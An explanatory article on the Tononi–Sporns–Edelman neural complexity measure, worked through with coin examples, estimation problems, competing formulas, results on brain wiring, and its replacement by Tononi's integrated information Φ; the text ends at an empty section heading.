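# Neural complexity: the Tononi–Sporns–Edelman measure and its path to integrated information

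## What neural complexity is and how it is calculated

Neural complexity is a quantity from information theory that is high when small groups of a system's elements behave more or less independently while the system as a whole behaves in a coordinated way. Researchers write it C_N, and many call it TSE complexity after the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman, who introduced it in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). They had the brains of higher vertebrates in mind, but the formula needs only a set of elements and the probability of every joint state they can take. They suggested in the abstract that it could also be applied to gene regulation and embryogenesis. Brain researchers still use it, for example in *Distance-dependent connectivity in the brain facilitates high dynamical and structural complexity* (December 2025), which examines why evolution might favour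 the brain's wiring pattern.

Areas of the cortex differ in anatomy and physiology, and damage to one of them can take away colour vision while leaving the perception of movement intact. Yet an animal perceives one scene and acts as one body. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman called the specialisation of areas functional segregation and their coordination functional integration. They defined the two at different scales so that a system could have both, even though specialised areas should be fairly independent statistically and coordinated areas should not. Segregation means that small subsets of the system are close to statistical independence, and integration means that large subsets depart from it strongly. C_N is an attempt to measure this combination with a single number.

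### Entropy, mutual information and integration

The calculation uses entropy, H, the average uncertainty about a system's state. If the possible states have probabilities p, then H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. Two independent fair coins have four equally likely joint states and so 2 bits. If the two coins always match, only two joint states remain and the pair has 1 bit.

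Mutual information, MI, measures how much knowing one part of a system reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

This gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits for two independent coins and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit for two coins that always match. If the coins match nine times in ten, the result is about 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric. It is 1 bit whether coin A copies coin B, B copies A, or both copy a third coin.

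Integration, I(X), extends the idea to any number of elements. It is the sum of the elements' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole:

I(X) = H(x₁) + H(x₂) + … + H(xₙ) − H(X)

For two elements, integration equals mutual information. Varley (2024), in *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information*, traces integration to Watanabe's "total correlation" of 1960, the name most information theorists still use. Three matching coins have an integration of 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Integration can also detect dependence that doesn't appear in any pair. In the parity example, two coins are tossed and a third is set to show heads only if exactly one of the first two did. Any two of the three coins are independent, so every pair has a mutual information of zero. But any two also determine the third, so the whole has only 2 bits of entropy and an integration of 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

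Integration alone cannot measure the balance that interested Tononi and colleagues, because it is largest when every element copies every other. Neural complexity therefore depends on how integration grows from small subsets to large ones.

### Two forms of the definition

For a system X of n elements, the definition is

C_N(X) = Σ [ (k/n) · I(X) − ⟨I(Xₖ)⟩ ], summed over k = 1, 2, …, n

Here ⟨I(Xₖ)⟩ is the average integration of all subsets with k elements. The term (k/n) · I(X) is the integration a subset of size k would have if integration grew in proportion to size, so it forms a straight line when plotted against k. The actual average never lies above that line, and C_N is the sum of the gaps between the two. Each gap is large only when the whole system is strongly integrated, which makes the line high, and small groups are nearly independent, which keeps the average well below the line.

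The other form divides the system in two. For each subset it takes the mutual information with everything outside the subset, averages over all subsets of the same size, and adds up the averages:

C_N(X) = Σ ⟨MI(Xₖ; X − Xₖ)⟩, summed over k = 1, 2, …, n/2

Intuitively, a subset can share much information with the rest of the system only if it can take many different states, which requires some independence among its elements. The subset must also be coordinated with the rest of the system, so that its states make a difference there.

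The two forms of C_N are related because the mutual information between two parts of a system equals the integration of the whole minus the integration within each part. Summing the average mutual information over every subset size from 1 to n − 1 counts each division twice, once for each side, so C_N in the integration form is exactly half of that sum. When n is odd, halving the sum is the same as stopping at (n − 1)/2, and the two forms agree. When n is even, subsets of size n/2 have complements of the same size, so the term for that size should be halved. The usual printed version of the mutual-information form counts it in full. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* (2016) uses this version, for instance. In *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019) give both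 forms as alternative expressions for one quantity, which is strictly true only for odd n. The discrepancy is minor in a large system but significant in a small one. For example, four copies of a coin score 1.5 bits in the integration form and 2 in the printed mutual-information form. All values from here on use the integration form, which was the original definition according to *Using Pareto optimality to explore the topology and dynamics*.

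### Four systems of four coins

Four elements are enough to show how the measure behaves. In each of the following systems, every element taken alone behaves like a fair coin with 1 bit of entropy, so the separate entropies add up to 4 bits. Single elements have no integration, and the gap at k = 4 is always zero because the subset is then the whole system.

Four independent fair coins have 4 bits of entropy together and an integration of 4 − 4 = 0. Every term in the sum is 0, so C_N is 0.

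If the system is four copies of one coin, each element has 1 bit of entropy and so does the whole, so I(X) = 4 − 1 = 3 bits. The straight line runs through 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 for subsets of one, two and three elements, while the actual values are 0, 1 and 2. The gaps are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to a C_N of 1.5 bits.

In *two independent pairs of copies*, coins 1 and 2 always match, as do coins 3 and 4, but the two pairs are independent. The whole has 2 bits of entropy and I(X) = 2 bits, so the line runs through 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for subsets of one, two and three coins. Two of the six possible pairs consist of matching coins and have 1 bit of integration each, so the average over pairs is 0.33. Every triple contains exactly one matching pair and therefore has 1 bit. The gaps are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5, and C_N is 1.67 bits.

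*Three coins and their parity.* The first three coins are independent, and the fourth shows heads exactly when an odd number of them do. The four coins together have 3 bits of entropy and I(X) = 1, so the line runs through 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. No pair or triple has any integration, so the gaps equal the line's values and C_N is again 1.5 bits.

| System | H(X) | I(X) | Gap at k = 1 | Gap at k = 2 | Gap at k = 3 | C_N (bits) |
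|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coins | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four copies of one coin | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Two independent pairs of copies | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| Three coins and their parity | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The mutual-information form gives the same value for the two pairs. Any single coin shares 1 bit with the other three. Of the six ways to choose two coins, two keep the matching pairs together and give 0 bits, while the other four split both pairs and give 2 bits. The average is 1.33 bits, and adding half of it, 0.67, to the 1 bit for single coins gives 1.67.

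### Complete dependence does not score zero

C_N is zero when the components of a system are completely independent, but it is positive when they are completely dependent in the sense of copying one another. For n copied coins, the mutual information across any division is 1 bit. There are n − 1 subset sizes, so halving the sum gives (n − 1)/2 bits, which rises with every coin added. The abstract of *A measure for brain complexity* describes C_N as low under both complete independence and complete dependence, but among the four systems above, the four copies tie with parity for the second-highest value.

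The description in the abstract makes sense only when a system's score is compared with an upper bound. A subset of k coins can share at most k bits with the rest, and at most the n − k bits that the rest can hold. Adding up these limits and halving gives an upper bound of n²/8 bits for even n. (For elements with more than two states, the unit is the maximum entropy of one element instead of the bit.) The bound grows with the square of the system's size, while the score of the copies grows only in proportion to size. Four copies score 1.5 bits against a bound of 2, or 75%. Ten copies reach 36% of the bound, and a hundred reach about 4%. The familiar curve that is low at both ends and high in the middle therefore describes large systems.

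Copied coins score lower because the whole system has only 1 bit of entropy, so the two parts of any division can share at most 1 bit of information. The copies reach that limit in every division.

A different difficulty is that the two separate pairs score higher than the four copies, even though the pairs exchange no information with each other. C_N is an average over divisions, so one division with no information across it lowers the average without bringing it to zero. C_N does not determine whether such a system counts as one integrated system. It does not count as one under Tononi's later measure Φ, which depends on the weakest division.

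### Which systems score highest

In *A probabilistic study of neural complexity*, Buzzi and Zambotti (2009) asked what a system with the greatest possible C_N looks like. They first rescaled C_N because its original form is not additive over independent systems. Two matching coins score 0.5 bits, but two such pairs with no link between them score 1.67 rather than 1. Dividing by (n + 1)/2 makes each pair score 0.33 and the two together 0.67. Buzzi and Zambotti observe that the original paper did not need this correction because it did not compare systems of different sizes. Without it, a larger system in such a comparison will look more complex merely because it is larger. With the correction, neural complexity belongs to a wider family of averages that Buzzi and Zambotti call intricacies, which treat all elements alike and are additive over independent systems. *Local intricacy and average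 sample complexity for amenable group actions* (2025) continues this work using the same normalised definition.

Neural complexity (C_N) is highest for two elements when each is a function of the other. For three elements, two kinds of system reach the maximum of 1 bit: those in which any two elements are independent and together determine the third, as in parity, and those in which all three are copies of one coin flip. Buzzi and Zambotti describe only the first kind as maximal, but their own formula for a fully synchronised system gives the second the same value.

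With four coins, the divisions can no longer all reach their maximum at once. A score of 2 bits would require every pair of coins to be independent and to determine the other pair, which is impossible. If the first two coins are independent, the third and fourth must each equal the parity of the first two or its opposite, so the third and fourth are not independent of each other. Two independent coins, their parity, and a copy of the first coin give a C_N of 1.83 bits, higher than any of the four systems in the table.

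Buzzi and Zambotti (2009), in *Approximate maximizers of intricacy functionals*, proved that the ratio of the highest possible C_N to the ceiling of n²/8 approaches 1 as n grows. They also found that if x is the entropy of the whole system as a fraction of its maximum, C_N can reach at most about (n²/2) · x(1 − x). This limit peaks at x = 1/2, so the highest-scoring systems have half the entropy they could have. In these systems, nearly all subsets with fewer than half of the elements behave like independent coins, and nearly all subsets with more than half determine the state of everything else. The same systems also come close to the maximum for every other intricacy, so the result does not depend on the weights that Tononi, Sporns and Edelman chose.

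This strongly supports the measure as a formal version of the 1994 idea, since the maximisers combine local independence with global dependence. It gives weaker support to the measure as a sign of brain-like organisation, because Buzzi and Zambotti reached the ceiling with random constructions. They chose a small set of permitted joint states at random and made them equally likely. For 20 coins, this would mean roughly a thousand permitted states out of a million. Such a system has no areas, no local neighbourhoods and no mechanism that an anatomist would recognise. Buzzi and Zambotti asked whether local rules or something like evolution could produce near-maximal systems, but left the question open.

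A system is exchangeable if swapping any of its elements leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as is true of both the copied coins and the parity system. Buzzi and Zambotti proved that, on their normalised scale, the maximum complexity grows in proportion to n, while the complexity of exchangeable systems grows more slowly than any power of n above two thirds. Numerical estimates suggest that growth for exchangeable systems is closer to the logarithm of n. A large system with a high score must therefore have elements that are related to one another in different ways. Functional specialisation requires such differences, but it is a much stronger property.

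### Copying, parity and the synergy reading

Copied coins and parity coins receive the same score at every system size, because any division of either system gives exactly 1 bit of mutual information between the two parts. Yet the systems differ in a way that ought to matter. Information is redundant when several elements each hold it, and synergistic when it is available only from several elements jointly. Copying is pure redundancy, whereas the dependence in the parity system appears only when all the elements are considered together. The gaps in the table reflect this difference in their order, running 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 for the copies and 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 for parity, but the score depends only on their sum, which is the same for both.

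Rosas and colleagues showed this by mixing a three-coin copy system with a three-coin parity system in varying proportions. C_N was the same for the pure copy system and the pure parity system. They also drew probability distributions at random and found that C_N had a correlation above 0.97 with a much simpler quantity, the sum of each element's mutual information with all the others. They concluded that C_N is a good measure of the overall strength of interdependence but "generally fails to detect synergistic phenomena". They proposed the O-information to tell these cases apart. It is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. For the four-element systems, it is +2 for the copies, −2 for parity and 0 for the two separate pairs.

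Varley later argued for a closer link between C_N and synergy. Suppose an observer first assumes that all elements are independent and then learns their true joint probabilities. The information gained is the integration I(X), which Varley splits into "atoms", each belonging to a particular combination of elements. For three elements, C_N is a weighted sum of these atoms. The atom for information available only from all three elements together has a weight of +1, the atom for information available from any single element has a weight of −1, and the others have weights in between. Varley infers that synergy raises C_N and redundancy lowers it, and that synergy itself reflects a balance of integration and segregation.

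The algebra is right, but "synergy" has an unusual meaning here. Varley works through the parity system and finds its 1 bit of integration in the top atom. The same steps applied to three copies of one coin also put 1 bit in the top atom. The copies have a second bit of integration, but it falls in an atom with a weight of zero, so C_N is 1 bit in both cases. The top atom measures how much less an observer needs to see all three coins after learning the true probabilities. An observer who believes the coins are independent must look at all three, while one who knows the true probabilities can stop after two, whether the third is a copy or a parity. The heavy penalties on redundancy also have no effect. Under the rule for shared information that Varley uses in the example, the atoms with weights of −1 and −2/3 depend only on the probabilities of individual elements. These don't change when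 the observer learns the true probabilities, so the atoms are always zero.

A narrower version of the reading holds. Among systems with equal I(X), a higher C_N means that less of the dependence is in small subsets and more of it appears only in large ones. This follows from the integration form of C_N, which rearranges into (n − 1)/2 times I(X), minus the sum of the average integrations of the subsets at each size below n. In bits, this is 1.5 − 0 for the parity system, 3 − 1.33 for the two pairs, and 4.5 − 3 for the four copies. Three coins and their parity therefore have the same C_N as four copies of one coin, 1.5 bits, so C_N can't distinguish them without I(X).

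## Estimating it for a network: choices, errors and results

The four-coin systems have known probabilities. For a brain or a simulated network, researchers have to estimate them from observed activity, and how they do so can change the score more than a real difference in brain state does.

### From recording to score

Researchers first choose a time scale and the elements, which may be neurons, electrodes or whole brain regions. They then record or simulate the activity, estimate how often each joint state occurs, compute the entropies of the system and its subsets, and average the entropies of subsets of the same size.

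Heiney, Ramstad and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal avalanche dynamics and functional connectivity elucidate information propagation in vitro*, followed these steps with rat cortical neurons grown on arrays of 64 electrodes. They counted a spike whenever the voltage moved more than seven standard deviations from its median, and divided the recordings into time bins of 1 to 32 milliseconds. Bin width matters because neurons that fire 10 milliseconds apart can count as active together in a 32-millisecond bin but not in a 1-millisecond bin. The choice of elements also matters, because each culture had 100,000 to 200,000 cells and the electrodes sampled only a few of them.

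The joint distribution is the hardest part to estimate. Suppose a researcher observes 20 independent fair coins 1,000 times. The true joint entropy is 20 bits and the true C_N is 0. But 1,000 observations can contain at most 1,000 different states, so the entropy calculated from the observed frequencies cannot exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The coins therefore appear to have about 10 bits of integration. Small subsets have few possible states, and each state appears often in the sample, so the coins within them correctly appear nearly independent. The estimated C_N is about 47 bits, close to the upper bound of 50. The sample has the same form as the random systems that Buzzi and Zambotti used to approach the maximum. Unless the researcher corrects for this bias, too little data can make noise look almost maximally complex.

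The usual shortcut is to assume that the activity has a multivariate Gaussian distribution and that its statistics stay constant over the recording. The entropy then depends only on the covariance matrix, COV, which contains the variance of each element and the covariance of each pair:

H(X) = ½ ln((2πe)ⁿ |COV(X)|)

Here |COV(X)| is the determinant of the matrix, and the natural logarithm gives the result in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For 64 electrodes, the researcher needs 2,080 variances and covariances instead of the probabilities of 2⁶⁴ states. The constant 2πe cancels out of C_N, leaving

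C_N(X) = ½ Σ [ ⟨ln |COV(Xₖ)|⟩ − (k/n) · ln |COV(X)| ], summed over k = 1, 2, …, n

However, covariances capture only linear relations between pairs. In the parity system, all covariances between different coins are zero, so the Gaussian formula gives a C_N of 0 instead of 1.5 bits. *K-th Nearest Neighbor (KNN) Entropy Estimates of Complexity and Integration* instead estimates the entropy of brain recordings from the distances between neighbouring data points.

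The number of subsets is a separate problem, because a system of n elements has 2ⁿ of them, about a million for 20 elements and 18 billion billion for 64. Researchers can average over a random sample of subsets at each size or merge elements. In *Distance-dependent connectivity in the brain facilitates high dynamical and structural complexity*, the mathematician Victor Barranca simulates 900 neurons but computes C_N from the average voltages of nine regions, which have only 512 subsets. In *Neural complexity and structural connectivity*, Barnett and Buckley (2009) derived an approximation that uses only the connection weights. The computation required grows polynomially with network size instead of exponentially, but the approximation is accurate only when the connections are weak.

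### Different formulas under one name

A cheaper quantity considers only divisions of one element against all the rest:

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ)

The term H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ) is the uncertainty that remains about element i when an observer knows the state of every other element. C(X) is the entropy of the system minus the sum of these terms, so it excludes entropy that belongs to single elements alone. Neuroscientists introduced C(X) as an approximation to C_N, and information theorists know it as the dual total correlation. In the copies, the pairs and the parity system, the other coins always determine the remaining one. The uncertainty terms are therefore zero, and C(X) equals the entropy of the whole system, which is 1, 2 and 3 bits respectively.

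Heiney and colleagues used another variant, from the Neural Complexity and Criticality Toolbox, a software package for analysing neural recordings. Heiney and colleagues attribute the formula to Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, but it differs from the 1994 definition:

c(X) = (1/n) · Σ [ ((k − 1)/(n − 1)) · I(X) − ⟨I(Xₖ)⟩ ], summed over k = 2, 3, …, n

The straight line now starts at zero for a single element, whereas the original line has a height of I(X)/n there. For the four copies, the line gives 1 bit for subsets of two coins and 2 bits for subsets of three. These match the actual values, so the score is zero. For the two pairs, both gaps are 0.33, and dividing their sum by four gives 0.17. For parity, the gaps are 0.33 and 0.67, which gives 0.25.

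| System | C_N (bits) | C(X) (bits) | Toolbox variant (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four copies of one coin | 1.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Two independent pairs of copies | 1.67 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Three coins and their parity | 1.50 | 3 | 0.25 |

Unlike C_N, the other two formulas rank parity highest and copies lowest among the dependent systems. C(X) is therefore a poor substitute for C_N when the dependence involves many elements at once. For example, a hundred coins with a single parity constraint have a C(X) of 99 bits, although any 99 of the coins are independent.

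Multiplied by n, the toolbox variant equals the original C_N minus half the integration, I(X). This subtraction removes the score that copied coins receive under C_N, so the variant fits the 1994 abstract's description of low complexity under complete dependence better than the 1994 formula does. But its values are not values of C_N, so comparing studies that used different formulas has little meaning.

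### Continuous signals and synchrony

Unlike coins, continuous variables have no upper limit on the information they can share. For two Gaussian elements with correlation ρ, the mutual information is

MI = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

The mutual information between two Gaussian elements is 0.14 nats at a correlation of 0.5, 0.83 at 0.9 and 1.96 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. For two elements, C_N is half of the mutual information, so it never falls as they become more dependent. With four Gaussian elements that are all equally correlated, C_N also grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, while the toolbox variant levels off at about 0.05 nats.

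Demonstrations that complexity rises and then falls as elements become more dependent on each other rely on how the modeller sets up the strongly dependent case. Trujillo, Stanfield and Vela (2017), in *The Effect of Electroencephalogram (EEG) Reference Choice on Information-Theoretic Measures*, drew this curve for C(X) with 72 Gaussian elements, following an example from 1994. They added 10% independent noise to each element, which kept every correlation below 1. Without noise, C(X) would grow without limit as the elements became identical.

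In *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, Gorka Zamora-López and colleagues objected that C_N does not identify networks that balance integration and segregation, although its creators intended it to. They strengthened the connections in network models until all the nodes were synchronised. C_N rose throughout and was highest in the synchronised state, where no segregation remains.

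They proposed a measure based on how widely the correlations between pairs of nodes vary. A researcher sorts the correlations into m bins of equal width and compares the proportion in each bin, p, with an even spread:

C = 1 − (m / (2(m − 1))) · Σ |p − 1/m|, summed over the m bins

The result is 0 if all the correlations fall into one bin, as when the nodes are all independent or all synchronised, and 1 if the correlations are spread evenly across the bins. Zamora-López and colleagues applied the measure to wiring maps of the roundworm *C. elegans* and of cat, macaque and human cortex. Every map reached a higher peak score than randomised versions that preserved only its modules or only its hubs, the nodes with unusually many connections. Removing the links between hubs lowered the score by 1.5% to 4.8%. Removing the same number of other links at random rarely lowered it as much, except in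 the human network, where 22% of random removals lowered it more. Brain scans of 16 resting people gave values close to the peak that the model predicted from human wiring.

This measure does fall at synchrony, but it uses only pairwise information. Four copies and the parity system both score zero, because every pair of copies has correlation 1 and every pair of parity coins has correlation 0. It is better understood as a different measure of the balance between segregation and integration than as a corrected estimate of C_N.

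### The choice of EEG reference

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, each measured as the difference between an electrode and a reference that the researcher chooses. Trujillo and colleagues recorded 22 students at rest from 72 electrodes and calculated C(X) from the same recordings with four references. For brain waves between 4 and 13 hertz, C(X) averaged 69.0 bits with the pair of electrodes behind the ears as the reference, 72.1 with the average of all electrodes, and 71.9 with an estimated point at infinity. A Laplacian transformation, which replaces voltages with estimates of the current flowing through the scalp, gave 79.7 bits. The integration I(X) instead fell from 191 bits with the ear reference to 155 with the Laplacian.

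Opening the eyes raised C(X) by 3.7 bits on average, about a third of the gap between the ear reference and the Laplacian. The increase appeared with all four references, so comparisons within one study can still be informative. Comparisons between studies are less reliable. Trujillo and colleagues mention that van Putten and Stam had earlier found higher C_N with the eyes closed.

In the 4–13 hertz band, statistical tests also rejected a joint Gaussian distribution for every one-second segment of the EEG data, so Trujillo and colleagues had to transform the data before applying the formula, which assumes one. They then checked how much of C(X) could come from the head itself, which spreads the electrical field of each brain source over many electrodes. They separated the recordings into nearly independent components, combined components from different moments, and mixed them back into electrode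 signals. These artificial recordings had no real coordination between components, but their average C(X) in this band was higher than that of the originals under every reference. With the Laplacian and the eyes closed, it was 100.6 bits, compared with 78.6 for the real data. A high C(X) at the scalp is therefore weak evidence of coordination between brain areas.

### Which wiring scores high

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman made the first claims about wiring in *A measure for brain complexity*, using simulated cortical areas. They found high C_N in networks with several features of real cortex: many connections, strong local links that bind cells into groups, patchy connections between the groups, and frequent reciprocal connections.

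In 2000, the same researchers searched for networks with high complexity. They started with random networks of 32 nodes and 256 connections, kept those with the highest scores, rewired them slightly and repeated the selection. The search produced densely linked groups with sparser, reciprocal connections between them. Connection maps of macaque visual cortex and cat cortex had similar groupings and also gave high complexity when the researchers simulated activity on them. However, Zamora-López and colleagues point out that the evolved networks lacked the hubs that link such groups in real brains.

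The Gaussian model behind the 1994 results contained an error. It described the activity of the network as

X(t) = X(t) · C + ε(t)

where C is the matrix of connection weights and ε is independent noise. The equation has the same time t on both sides, so solving it as it stands implies that the elements influence one another instantly. If activity instead advances in steps, each state depends on the previous one and the covariances are different. Barnett and Buckley found that the 1994 covariance matrix was wrong for such a process.

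If two elements excite each other with a weight of 0.5, the instantaneous solution gives them a correlation of 0.8. In the step-by-step process their correlation is 0, because each element responds to the other's previous state and receives its own fresh noise. C_N would then be zero for a pair with strong connections in both directions, which the measure's creators probably did not intend.

Barnett and Buckley replaced the model with one in continuous time, in which each element's activity decays steadily while input from the others and random noise push it up or down. The two elements now have a correlation of 0.5. For weak connections and no self-connections, the leading part of C_N in this model is

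C_N ≈ ((n + 1)/48) · Σ (Cᵢⱼ + Cⱼᵢ)², summed over all pairs of elements

Two one-way connections of weight 0.1 between different pairs add 0.01 each to the sum, or 0.02 together. If they instead connect the same pair in both directions, they add 0.04. If one of those two is excitatory and the other is equally strong but inhibitory, they cancel out.

Barnett, Buckley and Bullock (2010), in *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity*, used this approximation to relate C_N to a network's structure. They drew the connection weights at random and calculated the average score for each wiring diagram. To a first approximation, this average depends on the number of connections and reciprocal pairs. The next contribution comes from two kinds of three-element cycle: loops that return to their starting point, and triangles in which one element reaches another both directly and through a third.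 Longer cycles should have progressively less influence.

An earlier analysis by De Lucia, Bottaccio and colleagues, *A topological approach to neural complexity*, had instead found that C_N depended first on the numbers of nodes and links, then on how links were distributed among subsets and nodes. Barnett and colleagues objected that the calculation treated each subset as a separate network. The equations confirm this, since they divide the connection weights by n for the whole network but by k for a subset of k nodes. The objection is sound because C_N is supposed to measure how subsets behave as part of the larger system.

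The claim about reciprocal connections still holds after the correction, and a mathematical derivation now supports it. The claim about local groups also holds up well, since placing a fixed number of connections within groups creates more reciprocal pairs and triangles. Whether the claim about density holds depends on what the researcher keeps constant. Adding connections of the same excitatory strength raises the score, but researchers often rescale the weights so that networks have the same overall coupling strength. In a sparse random network with equal excitatory weights, doubling the number of connections then halves the weight of each one, and the leading part of C_N falls by nearly half.

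The idea that complexity peaks between local and random wiring is less robust. Barnett and colleagues placed nodes on a ring, made connections less likely with distance, and varied how quickly the probability fell. Without rescaling, a peak at intermediate reach could occur only if inhibition outweighed excitation, which is not thought to be true of mammalian cortex. They then simulated 100,000 networks of 30 nodes at each setting, with mostly excitatory weights and the same overall coupling strength. A peak appeared only when nodes had about five or fewer incoming connections on average.

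Barranca's 2025 study found a similar peak in a more detailed model. The model has nine cortical regions on a square grid, each with 100 spiking neurons, and the probability of a connection between regions falls with distance. Barranca calculated complexity both from the wiring between regions, using Barnett and Buckley's approximation, and from the simulated voltages. Both values were highest when connections reached over intermediate distances. Activity was nearly independent across regions when connections were too short and largely synchronous when they were too long. At the peak, the strengths of connections between regions spanned three to four orders of magnitude, which agrees well with measurements from macaques.

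The two scores did not match exactly, and the voltage-based score remained moderate in the synchronous networks, where the activity was no longer close to Gaussian. The model also weakens each connection from another region as a neuron receives more inputs. Barranca justifies this with evidence that real neurons adjust their connections similarly, but the adjustment resembles the rescaling that Barnett and colleagues needed to obtain a peak in mostly excitatory networks. The result supports the idea that distance-dependent wiring can produce high complexity under realistic conditions. It is weaker evidence for Barranca's suggestion that such wiring is widespread because of the complexity it produces, since shorter connections also save material and energy.

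## How neural complexity gave way to Φ

Four years after introducing C_N with Sporns, Tononi and Edelman made it part of a theory of consciousness, the dynamic core hypothesis, in *Consciousness and complexity* (1998). The hypothesis starts from the observation that each experience is unified and is one of an enormous number that the person could have had instead. They reasoned that the neural process behind experience must also be integrated and highly differentiated.

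Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), in a review also called *Consciousness and complexity*, reduce the hypothesis to two conditions. First, a group of neurons contributes directly to experience only if it belongs to a functional cluster that becomes integrated within hundreds of milliseconds. A functional cluster is a set of neurons with much stronger statistical ties to one another than to anything outside. Second, the cluster must be able to produce many different activity patterns, as indicated by high C_N. The first condition was needed because C_N does not distinguish a single system from two separate ones, as in the example of the two unconnected pairs of coins. The second rules out seizures and dreamless sleep, when large parts of the cortex are active together but in a stereotyped way. The hypothesis also implied that complexity would stay high in dreams, when the brain is largely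 cut off from the senses and the muscles.

Over the next six years Tononi, at first together with Sporns, replaced C_N with a new quantity, Φ.

### Injected noise instead of observed activity

Suppose two elements are not connected to each other but both copy the same random signal from outside. Their states always match, so they share 1 bit of mutual information and have a C_N of 0.5 bits, the same as if one were driving the other. Yet removing either would not affect the other. This problem did not arise in the 1994 simulations, where every element received its own independent noise and only the connections could produce correlations. In brain recordings, correlations may also come from shared input.

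Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, uses a digital camera as an example of a system that lacks integration. A sensor with a million binary photodiodes can enter 2^1,000,000 states, but cutting it into separate photodiodes would not change how the camera performs, because the photodiodes do not affect one another. C_N would still be positive for a camera pointed at ordinary scenes, since neighbouring points tend to be similarly bright.

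Effective information, EI, removes the influence of shared inputs. A researcher divides a set of elements into parts A and B, replaces the outputs of A with independent, maximally random noise, and measures how much of that noise appears in the states of B:

EI(A→B) = MI(A with maximum entropy; B)

The noise may reach B directly or through the rest of the system, as Tononi and Sporns (2003) show in *Measuring information integration*. The researcher then repeats the procedure from B to A and adds the two values. For the two elements that copy an outside signal, both values are zero. If element 2 copies element 1 instead, EI is 1 bit from 1 to 2 and 0 bits in the other direction.

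Effective information also covers everything A could do to B, including effects that never occur while the system runs undisturbed. A researcher therefore can't measure it by observation alone and needs either a complete model of the system or the ability to inject noise into any part of it. Nobody can inject noise this way into a part as large as half a brain.

### The weakest division and the search for complexes

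Φ replaces the average in C_N with the effective information across the weakest division. If four binary elements form two separate pairs, and each element adopts its partner's previous state, no influence crosses the division between the pairs. The Φ of the four elements is therefore zero, and Tononi concludes that they do not form a single system.

Finding the weakest division requires a correction for size. A single binary element can send or receive at most 1 bit, so the lowest raw EI would usually come from cutting off one element. Tononi therefore divides each EI by the smaller of the two parts' maximum entropies. The division with the lowest result is the minimum information bipartition, and Φ is the uncorrected EI across it. Suppose a system has eight binary elements, and cutting off one element gives an EI of 1.5 bits while cutting the system in half gives 4 bits. The corrected values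 are 1.5/1 = 1.5 and 4/4 = 1. If no other division scores lower, the cut in half is the weakest, and Φ is 4 bits.

The researcher also no longer decides in advance which elements make up the system. Tononi calculates Φ for every subset of two or more elements and discards any that lies inside a larger subset with a higher Φ. The remaining subsets with a Φ above zero are "complexes". In the example of the two pairs, each pair is a complex with a Φ of 2 bits, 1 in each direction. This search replaces the functional cluster used in 1998, so a single quantity now determines both the system's boundary and how much information it integrates.

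Tononi used small simulated networks to show how this could explain facts about the brain. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but losing it has little effect on consciousness. Its patches work largely independently, so Tononi modelled it as three weakly linked modules of eight elements each. The model formed three complexes, each with a Φ of 20 bits. A network optimised for Φ reached 74 bits. Its elements had different connections from one another, and each had a route to every other. Φ dropped considerably when Tononi made the connections uniform or broke them up into modules. Adding sensory pathways to a complex did not change which elements belonged to it, which fits the fact that people who lose their retinas as adults still have visual dreams.

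Φ can reproduce the pattern in these models, but Tononi designed them with the pattern in mind. In 2021, Sarasso and colleagues were still calling for recordings to confirm that the cerebellum and cortex differ in this way.

### From a correlate of consciousness to its quantity

Under the dynamic core hypothesis, a conscious brain must have high complexity. Tononi's 2004 theory goes further and identifies experience with the capacity to integrate information. In this theory, Φ measures this capacity, which is a fundamental quantity like mass or charge. Any physical system with a Φ above zero would then have some experience, whatever it is made of.

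Two of Tononi's predictions show how much Φ differs from C_N. He predicts that a brain in which no neuron was active, but every neuron was ready to respond, would be conscious, "perhaps that nothing was going on". Its C_N would be zero because its state never changes. He also predicts that a brain would be unconscious if its synapses were blocked and every neuron were stimulated to fire exactly as in a conscious person's brain. Its C_N would equal that of the conscious brain, since C_N depends only on the activity.

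Edelman did not adopt Φ. He and Anil Seth, then a colleague at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, continued to treat high complexity as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, which they thought had too many dimensions for any single number to measure. George Reeke, who worked with them on a critique of Φ in 2006, compared such a number to gross domestic product in Rockefeller University's *Measuring awareness is not as simple as a single number*. GDP may give the size of an economy but leaves out a vast number of details, and Reeke thought no number could capture a sense of personhood or of past and future. The group's objection also came from Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection, in which development and experience select the brain's circuits, somewhat as the immune system selects antibodies. On this view, researchers should study how a brain learns and develops as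 well as the properties of its finished network.

Part of this objection is mistaken, because Tononi never claimed that Φ describes what an experience is like. He represented the quality of an experience with a matrix of the effective information between all subsets of a complex. Two of his four-element networks, one in which a single element drives the other three and one connected as a chain, both have a Φ of 10 bits but different matrices, so by his account they would have different experiences.

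The two sides disagree about whether the amount of experience is a single physical quantity, and whether history matters to it. Tononi held that learning and evolution matter only because they build networks with high Φ. In his view, a network with the same causal structure would be just as conscious without a body, language or a sense of self. The evidence in the 2004 paper doesn't settle this, because the cerebellum and the sleeping cortex also fit Edelman's view that integration is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

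### A simple network with unlimited Φ

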